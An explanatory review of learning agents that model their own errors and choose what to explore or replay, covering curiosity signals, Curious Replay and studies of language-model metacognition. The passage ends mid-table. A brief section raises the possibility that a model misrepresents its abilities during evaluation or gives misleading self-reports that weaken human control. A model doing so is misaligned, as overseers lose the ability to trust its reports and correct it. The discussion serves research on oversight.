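# Learning agents that model themselves and choose what to revisit: adaptation, interpretability and control

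## What it means for an agent to model itself and revisit its experience

In machine learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and learns from what follows. Some agents also keep a self-model, a learned predictor of something about the agent itself, such as where its predictions go wrong, which tasks it can do, what happens inside its network or how its earlier attempts ended. The agent can use this model to direct its own learning, for instance by choosing which places to explore, which memories to train on again or which goals to practise. This could help robots and software agents cope with conditions their designers did not foresee. It also lets the agent make decisions that engineers used to make, which raises the question of whether people can still understand, predict and correct what the agent becomes.

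### The mouse, the simulated agent and the ball

Some of the interest in how agents use their memories goes back to a comparison of a mouse and a simulated agent at Stanford University. *AI Agents that "Self-Reflect" Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023), an article from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, describes how the researcher Isaac Kauvar put the mouse in an empty box and the agent in an empty virtual arena, then added a ball to each. The mouse soon approached the ball and kept coming back to it, while the agent seemed not to notice the ball.

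*Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) reports that mice touched the ball sooner if it appeared after ten minutes in the empty box than if it had been there from the start. The agent showed the opposite pattern, taking about ten times longer to make contact when the ball appeared after 500,000 time steps of exploration than when it was there from the start. With five mice and seven agent runs per condition, the comparison is a motivating case but weak evidence of how far agents in general lag behind animals.

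The ball had been in the agent's view for tens of thousands of steps, so lack of exposure does not explain the result. When the researchers rendered the agent's predictions as images, they still did not represent the ball properly. Kauvar told Stanford HAI that the team therefore wanted to choose "what to think about", meaning which past experiences the agent should learn from.

### How such an agent learns

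The agent in the arena learns by reinforcement learning, which runs as a loop. At each time step *t* the agent receives an observation *x*ₜ (here a small colour image), takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a reward *r*ₜ, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, π. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected sum of future rewards as large as possible:

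𝔼_π [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rewards can come from the environment, such as points in a game, or from the agent's own calculations, such as when it rewards itself for reaching something new or hard to predict. Researchers call the second kind curiosity, or intrinsic motivation, and it was the only kind available in the arena.

Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next given the agent's actions. The Stanford agent used a design called Dreamer, in which the agent repeatedly acts and stores what happens, trains its world model on stored sequences, and then trains its policy on imagined sequences that the world model generates. This greatly reduces the amount of real interaction needed, but the policy practises in the model's version of the world. If the imagined arena contains no proper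 ball, the policy gets no useful practice with one, so the agent seldom touches the real ball and the world model gets little new data to correct the error.

The agent stores its past interactions in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it, a process called experience replay. Each entry in the buffer is one transition, which consists of an observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. Replay lets the agent use the same data many times. It also mixes transitions from different times, so the agent doesn't train on a run of very similar moments. The usual method is uniform sampling, which gives each of the *N* stored transitions a 1/*N* chance of selection.

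Uniform sampling works well while the world stays the same. Suppose, however, that the buffer holds 500,000 steps from the empty arena and 50,000 from after the ball's arrival. More than nine-tenths of the training then goes to a room that the model already predicts well. The alternative is to give each transition *i* a priority *p*ᵢ and to select it with probability

*p*ᵢ / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ

which reduces to uniform sampling when all priorities are equal. Kauvar and colleagues traced the agent's slowness to uniform sampling, and the agent reached the ball much sooner once they set priorities by how poorly the model predicted a transition and how seldom it had trained on it.

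### Four things a self-model can be about

The simplest self-model tracks prediction errors. A world model produces an error each time it trains on a transition, and the agent can keep that error as a sign of what it has yet to learn. The Stanford method stores the error with the transition and updates it only when the agent trains on that transition again, which makes this self-model closer to a record than to a predictor. A fuller self-model would forecast the error before the agent acts.

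A competence model estimates which tasks an agent can do. This differs from predicting what will happen, since an agent can predict exactly how a cup will fall and still be unable to catch it. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, a paper on self-improving agents, give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and is built on a language model (a network trained to predict text). Voyager stores each new skill as program code, keeps track of what it can do and weighs candidate tasks before picking the next one. Other agents track learning progress, the change in competence at a goal over a period of practice, because high competence may mean that nothing is left to gain and low competence may mean that the goal is out of reach.

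A self-model can also cover the agent's internal states, the patterns of activity inside its network, which can hold information that its output leaves out. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) is a philosophical paper on agents that fail to act on evidence of their own unreliability. It draws on findings that a language model's internal states while it answers carry signs of whether the answer is wrong.

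Finally, an agent can examine its own past attempts. Reflexion, a method for language agents, uses feedback on earlier tries to improve the next try at the same task. In Generative Agents, a simulation of characters going about daily life, each character draws general conclusions from many events, stores them, and uses them to plan. Liu and van der Schaar count only the Generative Agents approach as reflection on the agent's long-term development. Both methods involve retrospection, in which the agent writes an account of what happened and what to learn from it.

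### Monitoring oneself and acting on the result

Psychologists separate monitoring, in which a system assesses its own processes, from control, in which it changes what it does as a result. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), includes both in its definition of metacognition, the general term for a system's knowledge and regulation of its own thinking. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026) is stricter, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if the result is available for evaluation or control, so a confidence score that no later process uses would not qualify.

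Researchers often use the word more loosely than that. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that many papers apply it to any system that reviews and revises its output. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a taxonomy of what agents do, found that descriptions of agents "reflecting" more often meant thinking about past behaviour than fixing it.

The distinction matters in practice because a model may represent how good its answer is without reliably acting on that information (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on sixteen language models. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight domains and marked a domain as weak if the model scored below its own median there. The models then worked on tasks whose parts drew on different domains. The failure rate, defined as the share of weak-domain parts that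 a model took on alone and got wrong, averaged 0.600. Showing the models their own accuracy scores left it almost unchanged at 0.605, while adding an instruction about what to do with the scores lowered it to 0.514. On this evidence, telling a model where it is weak does little by itself to make it careful there. However, the study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and newer systems have since overtaken the only leading proprietary model it tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

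*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested twenty models by asking them, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers at a rate 39.4 percentage points higher than right ones. In a separate task that offered a hint before answering, the same model answered without the hint 98.6% of the time. Cacioli reads this as monitoring without regulation. But taking a hint halved the credit, and the model scored 0.910 out of 1 on that task, so answering directly was usually the better choice. A test of control has to rule out the possibility that an agent rarely asks for help because it rarely needs it.

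### Everyday words with technical meanings

Several terms in this literature sound like claims about an inner life. An "experience" is an entry in a replay buffer. When Stanford HAI writes that agents "in a sense" "self-reflect", the mechanism is a change in sampling probabilities. *Exploration Through Introspection* (Petrowski and Gašić, 2026) describes a "self-aware" reward model for an agent that moves around a simple grid. A statistical method for inferring hidden conditions estimates a "pain-belief" from the agent's observations, and that estimate becomes part of the agent's reward. "Introspection" here means self-description that is accurate because it depends on the internal state it describes. Language models have so far met that standard only some of the time. None of these uses implies consciousness, and Liu and colleagues note that metacognition does not necessarily require it.

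### Adaptiveness, interpretability and controllability

Adaptiveness is how well an agent copes with change, and the natural measure is how quickly it recovers. Kauvar and colleagues counted the steps until the agent's fifth contact with the ball. In another test, they restricted the movements of simulated bodies, lifted the restriction after 500,000 steps and compared how much reward the agents were collecting at 750,000 steps. Speed alone can make an agent look better than it is if it forgets old skills as it learns new ones, so the team also changed the background of a scene and later changed it back. Liu and van der Schaar suggest measuring how fast an agent learns a task it has never seen. They warn that the tests have to change as the agent does to keep distinguishing good learners from poor ones.

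Interpretability is how well people can find out what a system represents and why it acts as it does. One way to measure it is by how accurately an outsider can predict or explain the agent. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* cites a 2025 result in which a classifier that read a language model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, while the model's own judgement of its answers scored 0.74. The figures are for one model and one set of questions, but they show that a system can be fairly readable from outside and still be mediocre at judging its own answers.

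Controllability is how reliably people can direct, correct or stop a system, including after it has learned more. The measure is the success rate of attempted corrections, ideally taken again after further training to check that the corrections last. Wang's experiment offers a partial example. In one condition, an outside program took the decision away from the model and diverted work in the model's weak domains. The failure rate fell to 0.143, partly because diverted work does not count as a failure. Of the diversions, 38.7% were unnecessary. The success rate of the whole system is a fairer measure, and it rose from 0.373 to 0.475 when whoever received the diverted work was right only about half the time.

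One of these quantities can change without the others. Wang could only send inputs to the models and read their outputs, so the routing program improved control without revealing anything about why the models failed. An agent might also recover quickly from every change even if nobody can predict what it will learn next.

### Two competing hypotheses

One hypothesis is that self-chosen learning makes an agent opaque and hard to steer. Anyone can inspect the training data and its order in advance if engineers fix them, but when the agent chooses, the data depend on what it has learned so far, and a small error in its self-model can decide what it studies next. Liu and van der Schaar favour giving agents more say over their own learning, but warn that unsafe behaviour and misaligned values are harder to deal with when these choices aren't transparent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in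 *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent's statements about itself are hard to verify and may mislead people in ways that weaken their control. Liu and colleagues add that a dishonest model could use knowledge of itself to misrepresent its abilities during evaluation.

The rival hypothesis is that a self-model gives people explicit information that they can read and act on. An overseer can log an agent's priorities, competence estimates and written retrospections, compare them with the facts and perhaps edit them. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of asking models to report their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of laboriously analysing their internals. An honest model with good self-knowledge could also flag faults that its developers had missed, such as the effects of tampered training data.

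The hypotheses predict different results from an experiment in which one copy of an agent chooses its own training data and another follows a fixed schedule. If the first hypothesis is right, outsiders should find the self-directed copy harder to predict and correct. If the second is right, outsiders who can see the self-model should do better than those who see only behaviour, and editing the self-model should change what the agent does. Both could be true of an agent that is hard to predict from its behaviour but easy to predict from its self-model. Much depends on whether the self-model drives the behaviour. A priority in a replay buffer does so by construction, because it sets the sampling probability, but a language model's statement about itself is not guaranteed to.

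## Curiosity guided by a model of one's own errors

An agent that can forecast its prediction errors, instead of only recording them, can seek out situations its world model predicts badly and learn from them. In 2018, a team at Stanford built such a forecaster as a separate neural network, almost three decades after simpler curiosity signals were introduced.

### From surprise to disagreement

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for observations that its world model failed to predict. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, a position paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote, place this idea near the start of the research tradition on artificial curiosity. In its simplest form, the reward is the squared distance between the predicted observation x̂ and the actual one:

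*r*ₜ = ‖ x̂ₜ₊₁ − *x*ₜ₊₁ ‖²

As the model learns, familiar places stop paying and the agent moves on.

Camera images make this harder, because predicting every pixel is difficult and many pixels don't matter. *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) describes a solution that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017. A network first learns to infer which action led from one image to the next. The agent then predicts the network's features instead of the pixels, which leaves out much of the scenery unrelated to its actions.

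Count-based methods reward rarity instead of error. An observation that the agent has met *N* times earns a bonus of about 1/√*N*, so the hundredth encounter earns a tenth as much as the first. Exact counts help little when almost every camera image is new. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, explain a workaround that Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, which infers a "pseudo-count" from how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after the predictor sees it once more. If the probability barely changes, the observation must already be familiar.

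A third signal is disagreement among several models that the agent trains on its experience. The agent earns a reward where their predictions differ, since models trained on enough examples of something tend to make similar predictions about it. Pathak and colleagues used such an ensemble in 2019 to handle environments with randomness.

### An agent that forecasts its own mistakes

*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with two networks that learn at the same time, a world model and a self-model. One version of the world model predicts the next image in compressed form. Another version, which produced the richest behaviour, infers an action from the images before and after it. Its loss measures how wrong the inferred action is.

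The self-model predicts that loss. It takes the last two images and a candidate action, and looks *T* steps into the future. For each step *i* it gives a probability *p*ᵢ(*c*) that the world model's loss will fall into bin *c*, where higher-numbered bins stand for larger losses. Sorting losses into bins turns the forecast into a classification problem, which is easier to train. The agent then adds up the expected bins to get a score for the action:

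σ(*a*) = Σᵢ Σ_c *c* · *p*ᵢ(*c*)

Suppose there are two bins, numbered 0 and 1, and the self-model predicts three steps ahead. An action with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 of causing a high loss at those steps scores 2, while one with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores 1.

The agent draws its action at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βσ(*a*)). The constant β sets how strongly the scores affect the choice. With β = 1, the two actions have weights of e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the agent chooses the first about 73% of the time. With β = 5 it chooses the first about 99% of the time, and with β = 0 it ignores the scores. In the experiments the agent sampled 1,000 random candidate actions at each step, scored them all and drew one.

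Once the agent has acted, the world model makes its inference and the program stores the resulting loss. Training then adjusts the world model to reduce its losses and the self-model to predict them. The two networks therefore have opposing effects, as the world model removes errors while the self-model finds new ones. The losses that the self-model must predict also change during training, because they depend on a world model that is still improving and on actions the agent has yet to choose. Haber and colleagues trained on a buffer of only the latest 250 steps from each simulation, so the self-model learned mostly from recent losses.

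### What the agent did in the playroom

The team put the agent in a simulated room ten metres square, with one or two objects drawn from a set of sixteen shapes. The agent could turn, move forwards and backwards, and apply forces to any object in view and within two metres. Nothing in the room gave a reward. One control agent trained the same world model but acted at random. Another chose its actions through the self-model, but the image-processing part of its world model kept its random initial weights.

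At first all the agents mostly moved about and seldom touched anything. The curious agent's loss fell as it learned how its own movements changed the view. Then the loss rose again because the agent had started seeking out objects, whose motion is much harder to infer. With two objects, a version that looked 40 steps ahead later entered a stage where it brought both objects close and played with them together, but a version that looked five steps ahead never did. In a companion paper, *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018), looking 20 steps ahead was also not enough.

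Afterwards the researchers tested whether the networks' visual features were useful for tasks on which they had never trained:

| Measure (one object in the room) | Random actions | Curious, frozen image features | Curious, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with an object in reach | 0.4% | 47.9% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy at inferring forces on objects | 42.1% | 33.1% | 51.1% |
| Error in locating the object (pixels) | 5.94 | 10.14 | 4.36 |
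| Accuracy at recognising the shape | 12.3% | 22.0% | 28.5% |
| Error in detecting an object's presence | 0.92% | 3.0% | 0.92% |

Training with two objects widened the gap in recognition accuracy, to 39.7% for the curious agent against 16.1% for the random one. Guessing among sixteen shapes would give about 6%. The curious agent was still almost as good as the random agent at what it had learned first, correctly inferring its forward movement in 95.3% of easy cases, against 96.0%.

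These results show that seeking error can produce much better training data than acting at random. They don't show that an explicit self-model is better than other forms of curiosity, because none of the controls received prediction error as an ordinary reward without forecasting it. The agent with frozen features spent nearly half its time with objects even though its world model inferred forces badly, so spending time with objects doesn't by itself show that an agent is learning to understand them.

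### Errors that never shrink

An agent that seeks error can fixate on something it will never learn to predict. Researchers call this the white-noise problem, or the noisy TV problem, after a television that shows random static. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin flip is ½, and its squared error is always ¼. A learnable toy may start with a larger error, but once the agent's error on the toy falls below ¼, the coin becomes more rewarding and remains so.

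A similar problem arose in the playroom. When the agent pushes an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move however hard the push, so the agent can't infer the force from the images, and no amount of training removes the error. Haber and colleagues tried Pathak's method of predicting compressed features, but were unsure whether it fully solved the problem. The agent that used this method had an object in reach in only 12.8% of frames, compared with 61.1% for the version that inferred actions.

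The feature method helps most when the noise has nothing to do with the agent, as with leaves moving outside a window. It is less reliable when the agent can cause the noise, for instance by changing channels on the television, because the features have to preserve the results of the agent's actions. Rewarding disagreement among an ensemble of models works better in that case. Given enough data, every model should predict ½ for the coin, so their disagreement shrinks even though their errors do not. Another remedy is to reward learning progress, which is zero for the coin because the error never falls.

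Viteri and colleagues tested several signals mathematically in an environment built to separate variety from useful evidence. In it, a machine has an alarm that may ring once after an unknown delay or never ring. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but switches off a colourful display. Otherwise, it keeps the display, whose random behaviour it already understands, and can never inspect the machine.

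Ideal agents that maximise surprise choose the display, as do those that maximise the count bonus if the scoring period is at least 64 steps. The display keeps producing different outputs, while an inspected machine shows almost only zeros, and the count bonus shrinks with each repeat. Rewarding empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can influence its future observations, leads to the same choice because the display responds to button presses. The problem therefore affects several measures of novelty and influence as well as prediction error.

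Information gain does better in this environment because it rewards the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which possible world it is in, and the display does not reduce that uncertainty. But this advantage depends on valuing early information more than late information. Without a discount, every policy eventually collects the same two bits, because the agent can also learn about the alarm by waiting. Other rewards for changes in belief can also go wrong. Two of those that Viteri and colleagues examined favour learning three facts one at a time over learning four at once.

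These proofs assume agents that already maximise their reward perfectly, so they don't show how often agents in training get stuck on noise. They do show that better training alone will not fix a badly chosen signal, since a more capable agent rewarded for seeking error would find the noise sooner.

### What an observer gains and a designer loses

Haber and colleagues' self-model makes part of the agent's decision visible. The researchers sampled 1,000 actions at a given moment, used the self-model to predict the loss of each, and plotted the predictions as a coloured map around the agent. In one sequence, the agent begins with no object in view, and the map shows higher expected loss for turning round. Later it shows higher expected loss for moving towards a distant object, and then for turning to keep a nearby one in sight.

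The agent computes its action probabilities from the scores in such a map, so anyone who has the scores and β can calculate the probabilities exactly. An overseer could also remove unwanted actions from the list of candidates before the agent draws one. The companion paper presents ease of visualisation as a benefit of predicting the loss separately for each future step. A map like this would be harder to get from an agent that learns a policy with error as its reward, since that agent need not represent its forecasts separately.

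The map shows where the agent expects its world model to fail but not why, so a learnable toy and a source of pure noise can look alike. It also covers a few seconds of behaviour at most, so an observer could not use the map of an agent that is learning to move about to predict that it will later start gathering objects. Haber and colleagues offer the maps as illustrations and did not measure whether they helped people predict the agent's behaviour.

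The designer gives up the ability to specify what the agent should achieve. The agent collected objects without being told to, because two objects together were harder for its world model to predict than one. It would have pursued any other source of high loss in the same way. This is harmless in a simulated playroom, but a household robot with the same policy might drop plates because a falling plate is harder to predict than one on a shelf. The score has no term for damage, so the designer would have to add a separate restriction.

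It is also unclear how much freedom the agent had. According to the paper's supplement, the team set the boundary between low and high loss by hand, "tuned for object attention". In the one-object experiments, this boundary lay above nearly all the losses from the agent's own movement and below nearly all those from playing with an object. Because there were only two bins, the self-model was in effect predicting whether the agent would be playing with the object. The agent still had to discover how to find an object and keep it in view, but its designers had used their knowledge of objects to decide which errors would count as interesting.

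This gives designers some control back, since they can change the bins, the horizon, β or the prediction task. But none of these settings directly specifies a behaviour. The team learned by running the experiments that lengthening the horizon led the agent to gather objects, and that changing the prediction task removed that stage.

### Gridworld agents that infer their own "pain"

A self-model that guides exploration can also track something other than prediction error. In Petrowski and Gašić's study, an agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid and collects a point for each step it spends on a food square. It computes a "happiness" signal from up to three parts: the food itself, how the food compares with what the agent expected, and how the food compares with a fixed standard. If happiness falls below zero, the agent registers a "noxious" observation, and otherwise a "harmless" one. A hidden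 Markov model turns the sequence of observations into a "pain-belief", the probability that the agent is in pain, and the agent subtracts a multiple of this probability from its reward.

The researchers compared two versions of the pain model with agents that had none, and chose the best settings for each by searching more than 300,000 reward functions. In the harder test, the food moved every 1,250 steps during a run of 5,000. Agents that otherwise received only the food reward spent an average of 1,586.5 steps on the food without a pain model, 3,101.8 with the "normal" pain model and 4,142.5 with the "chronic" one. Petrowski and Gašić conclude that performance improves when an agent models its own aversive states.

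The published settings suggest a simpler explanation for much of this gain. In the chronic model, a noxious observation has a probability of 0.6 whether or not the agent is in pain, so observations carry no information about its state. Its belief starts at 0.777 and stays there (0.777 × 0.8 + 0.223 × 0.7 ≈ 0.777), so the agent subtracts the same amount at every step. With the best food-only settings, its reward is about zero on the food and −0.7 everywhere else. The normal model responds to observations, but a food-only agent never has happiness below zero, so it only sees "harmless" and its belief settles near 0.05.

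A constant penalty can encourage exploration without any self-knowledge. If the agent's estimates of each action's value start at zero, every action it tries without success soon looks worse than those it hasn't tried. When the food moves, the old location also loses its value quickly. Petrowski and Gašić themselves say that the chronic model comes close to a constant penalty.

A fairer test of introspection is one where the inferred pain varies. When the reward depended only on how food compared with expectations, and the food moved, agents scored 2,371.0 without a pain model, 3,896.3 with the normal model, which responds to an internal state, and 4,197.7 with the constant model, which applies a fixed penalty. Neither model significantly helped agents whose reward depended only on comparison with a fixed standard, which already works much like a constant deduction. When the food stayed in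 one place, the normal model beat the constant one in five of the seven combinations of reward parts tested, but each time by less than 1%.

The same experiment shows that an agent's internal signals can be misleading if taken at face value. The chronic agent collected more food than the normal agent, even though its total "well-being" was negative throughout its life. An observer who took the label literally would have judged the more successful agent to be doing worse.

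### Curiosity in the training of language models

Language models have brought curiosity signals back into use for a different reason. Developers often train these models on mathematics problems by rewarding correct final answers. A model that finds one successful approach may soon stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable:

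*B* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log π(*o*ₜ | earlier text)

Here *T* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and π is the probability that the model gave to each token *o*ₜ. The bonus also has a white-noise problem, since random text is improbable too. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness and reduce it as training goes on.

On a model with four billion parameters, the bonus raised average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. It added 2.5 percentage points on each of the two hardest benchmarks, which are sets of problems from the American AIME competition. That is less than one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. The gain disappeared when the bonus stayed at full strength throughout training. The team had also tried counting similar answers, but nearly all answers fell into the same few groups, so they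 could not use the counts to identify new reasoning.

A second version uses several predictors to estimate how likely the model's unfinished answer is to succeed, and gives a larger bonus the more their estimates differ. This comes closer to a self-model, because the predictors estimate the model's own chance of success. Average accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.6% with sixteen predictors, but only to 46.6% with two. The results don't include the variation across repeated training runs, which matters when the gains are this small.

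As a side effect, the first bonus made the model's confidence a better guide to its accuracy, which could help people overseeing it. During ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it stayed less confident in its wrong answers, because a confident wrong answer earned less than a hesitant wrong one.

Other teams have tried variations on these signals. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) adds a penalty so that a few very improbable tokens cannot dominate the bonus, and *Count Counts* (2025) uses a learned pseudo-count to reward unfamiliar lines of reasoning. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards answers whose internal representations differ from those of other answers to the same prompt. *CURIO* (2026) trains a small network to predict how the model's internal state changes from one token to the next and uses the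 prediction error as a bonus. It cautions that a high error does not establish that the text means anything new.

Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling such methods curiosity. A bonus for improbable text measures how varied the model's output is, whereas the agent in the playroom looked for errors in its predictions of how the world responds to its actions. A model may have many likely ways to phrase a fact it has learned well, and it may write fluently about something it has never checked. They accept that varied output is useful, but argue that it does not improve the agent's model of its environment. The distinction is less clear for an agent solving a mathematics problem, where there is little environment beyond the text, than for one that runs experiments or searches for information.

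One experiment did reward novelty in what an agent found. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent that answers questions by retrieving paragraphs, and gave it a bonus for collecting a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same training batch had collected. Rewarding only correct answers expanded the range of problems the agent could solve more than training with the bonus did. The comparison was uneven, because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. Before training, the model also tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little for the bonus to add.

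Amayuelas and colleagues consider WorldLLM, another team's system, closer to the older idea. It keeps hypotheses about its environment as ordinary sentences, revises them after each round of observations and chooses actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. Prediction error worked better in WorldLLM than learning progress, which was hard to estimate. The hypotheses are easier to interpret than the playroom agent's coloured maps because a person can read them directly, but people had to specify in advance what kinds of hypothesis the system could form.

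## Choosing which stored experiences to learn from again

An agent can use its own errors to choose which past experiences to study again, as well as which new ones to seek. Studying past experiences requires no new interaction with the world. In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that an agent learns faster if it more often replays the memories whose rewards it misjudged most. The Stanford team behind the ball experiment adapted the idea in 2023 for agents that learn a world model.

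### Replay by value error

Many reinforcement learning agents learn a value function *V*(*x*), which estimates the total discounted reward the agent will collect from observation *x* onwards. After each transition, the agent can compare this estimate with a better-informed one that combines the reward it has just received with the value of the position it has reached. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

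δ = *r* + γ*V*(*x*′) − *V*(*x*)

Suppose an agent values its position at 2, receives a reward of 1 and moves to a position that it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 4.5 − 2 = 3.5, so the first position was worth much more than the agent had estimated.

In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015) set each transition's priority by the size of its TD error. Ideally, an agent would replay whatever it could learn most from, but it cannot measure that directly. The TD error is a reasonable substitute that the agent already computes in order to learn.

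The team illustrated the potential gain with a toy environment in which the agent must choose the right action *n* times in a row to earn a reward, and one wrong action ends the attempt. Random actions succeed with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or once in 1,024 attempts for *n* = 10, so few of the attempts stored in the buffer are successes. An idealised program that always picked the most useful transition learned exponentially faster than one that sampled uniformly. Replaying the transition with the largest TD error also substantially reduced the number of updates needed.

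This greedy rule has drawbacks in richer environments. The agent updates a stored error only when it replays the transition, so one with a small error on the first visit may never get a second look. Random rewards can produce large errors that teach nothing, and training on the same few transitions leads to overfitting. Schaul and colleagues therefore drew transitions at random, with probability

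*P*(*i*) = *p*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^α

The exponent α controls how strongly priorities affect which transitions are replayed. At α = 0, every transition is equally likely to be chosen. At α = 0.6, which the team used for Atari video games, a transition with an error of 1 is about four times as likely to be chosen as one with an error of 0.1. New transitions enter the buffer at the highest priority so far, so they are likely to be replayed early.

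Uneven sampling biases learning, because a lucky outcome replayed ten times will look more common than it is. To correct for this, the method multiplies each update by a weight, (1 / (*N* · *P*(*i*)))^β. With β = 1, a transition drawn at four times the uniform rate gets a quarter of the usual update. The team started β at 0.4 and raised it to 1 by the end of training, when they expected the bias to matter most.

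Prioritised replay raised the median score of DQN, an agent that learns from screen images, from 48% to 106% across 49 Atari games, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%. It improved the score in 41 of those games. It also raised the median score of a stronger version of the agent from 111% to 128% across 57 games. That version needed only 38% of the usual training to match its median score with uniform replay.

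### Curious Replay

The TD error shows where an agent misjudges future reward, but a Dreamer agent also needs accurate predictions of its surroundings, because it trains its policy inside the world model. To check whether sampling was the problem in the arena, Kauvar and colleagues emptied the agent's buffer when the ball appeared. The model then trained only on new data, and in two runs the agent reached the ball much sooner. But clearing the buffer works only if something detects the change, and it deletes all the data from before it.

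Their method, Curious Replay, keeps the old memories and changes the odds of selecting them. The program gives each new transition a priority of 100,000 and a replay count of zero. It then draws a batch according to the priorities, trains the world model and policy on it, and records the world model's loss ℒ for each transition. Finally, it gives each transition in the batch a new priority and adds one to its count:

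*p* = *c*β^*v* + (|ℒ| + ε)^α

Here *v* is the number of times the agent has already replayed the memory, so the first term shrinks with each replay. This β is a different constant from the one in Schaul and colleagues' correction. The second term is larger for memories that the model predicts badly, and the small constant ε keeps it above zero. The loss combines errors in the predicted image and reward with a measure of the difference between the compressed state the model forecasts and the one it infers after seeing the image.

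The team used *c* = 10,000, β = α = 0.7 and ε = 0.01. For a memory whose loss stays at an illustrative 100, the priority changes as follows:

| Earlier replays, *v* | Count term | Loss term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 25 | 10,025 |
| 5 | 1,681 | 25 | 1,706 |
| 10 | 282 | 25 | 308 |
| 17 | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| 30 | 0.2 | 25 | 25 |

The loss term overtakes the count term at *v* = 17. Before that, the model's errors have little influence. A memory with a loss of 1,000 has a loss term of 126. It is only about 1% more likely to be replayed than the memory in the table when *v* = 0 for both, but five times as likely once both count terms are negligible. In effect, the agent replays every new memory often at first and only later chooses among memories by difficulty.

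Even in a large buffer, new memories are also much more likely to be selected than under uniform sampling. If 500,000 well-studied memories each have a priority of 25, a single new memory has a 0.8% chance of selection on each draw. Under uniform sampling, its chance would be 0.0002%, about 4,000 times lower.

The published algorithm does not correct for uneven sampling, unlike Schaul and colleagues' method. In a world with random outcomes, a model that trains more often on rare events may therefore overestimate how often they happen.

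### Faster recovery after a change

In the ball test, the team compared uniform sampling, TD priorities and Curious Replay, with seven runs of each. All three agents chose their actions using the same curiosity reward, based on disagreement among an ensemble of models, so they differed only in how they selected memories. With Curious Replay, the agent made its fifth contact within 50,000 steps of the ball's arrival, more than six times faster than with uniform sampling. TD priorities helped slightly, but the results varied widely between runs.

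The benefit was in speed, as all three agents had touched the ball a similar number of times by step 900,000. Curious Replay gave no advantage when the ball was there from the start. With it, the agent's times were roughly equal in the two conditions, whereas mice were faster when the ball was new. The team had chosen the method's settings using this same test, which probably makes the result look better than it is. However, every setting they tried beat the baseline. The slowest took about 250,000 steps, compared with 370,000 for the baseline.

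The tests with restricted bodies used an external reward and the same settings. The three tasks were catching a ball in a cup, swinging a pole upright and making a simulated cheetah run. At step 750,000, which was 250,000 steps after the restrictions ended, agents with Curious Replay averaged 508 out of a possible 1,000 points and those with uniform sampling averaged 121, with six runs per method. These results are stronger evidence than the ball test because the agents had to learn to use new movements as well as notice that something had changed.

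### Crafter in 2023 and now

Crafter is a survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. Many achievements depend on earlier ones, so the agent's own progress keeps changing what it can do. If *s*ᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent completes achievement *i*, its score is

exp( (1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ) ) − 1

This formula rewards breadth. An agent that completes every achievement in half its episodes scores 50, while one that always completes eleven of them and never completes the rest scores about 9.

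DreamerV3, the 2023 version of Dreamer, scored 14.5% with uniform replay, 17.0% with TD priorities and 19.4% with Curious Replay, while humans scored around 50%. The two priority methods had ten runs each, and the 14.5% came from the earlier DreamerV3 paper. Curious Replay raised the older DreamerV2's score only from 11.7% to 12.0% with the standard settings, well within the variation between runs, and to 13.2% after tuning. Training DreamerV2 eight times as much per step of play raised its score to 15.7% with Curious Replay but didn't help without it, when it scored 11.0%.

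The team also removed each part of the formula in turn:

| Sampling method | Steps to fifth contact with the ball | DreamerV3's Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
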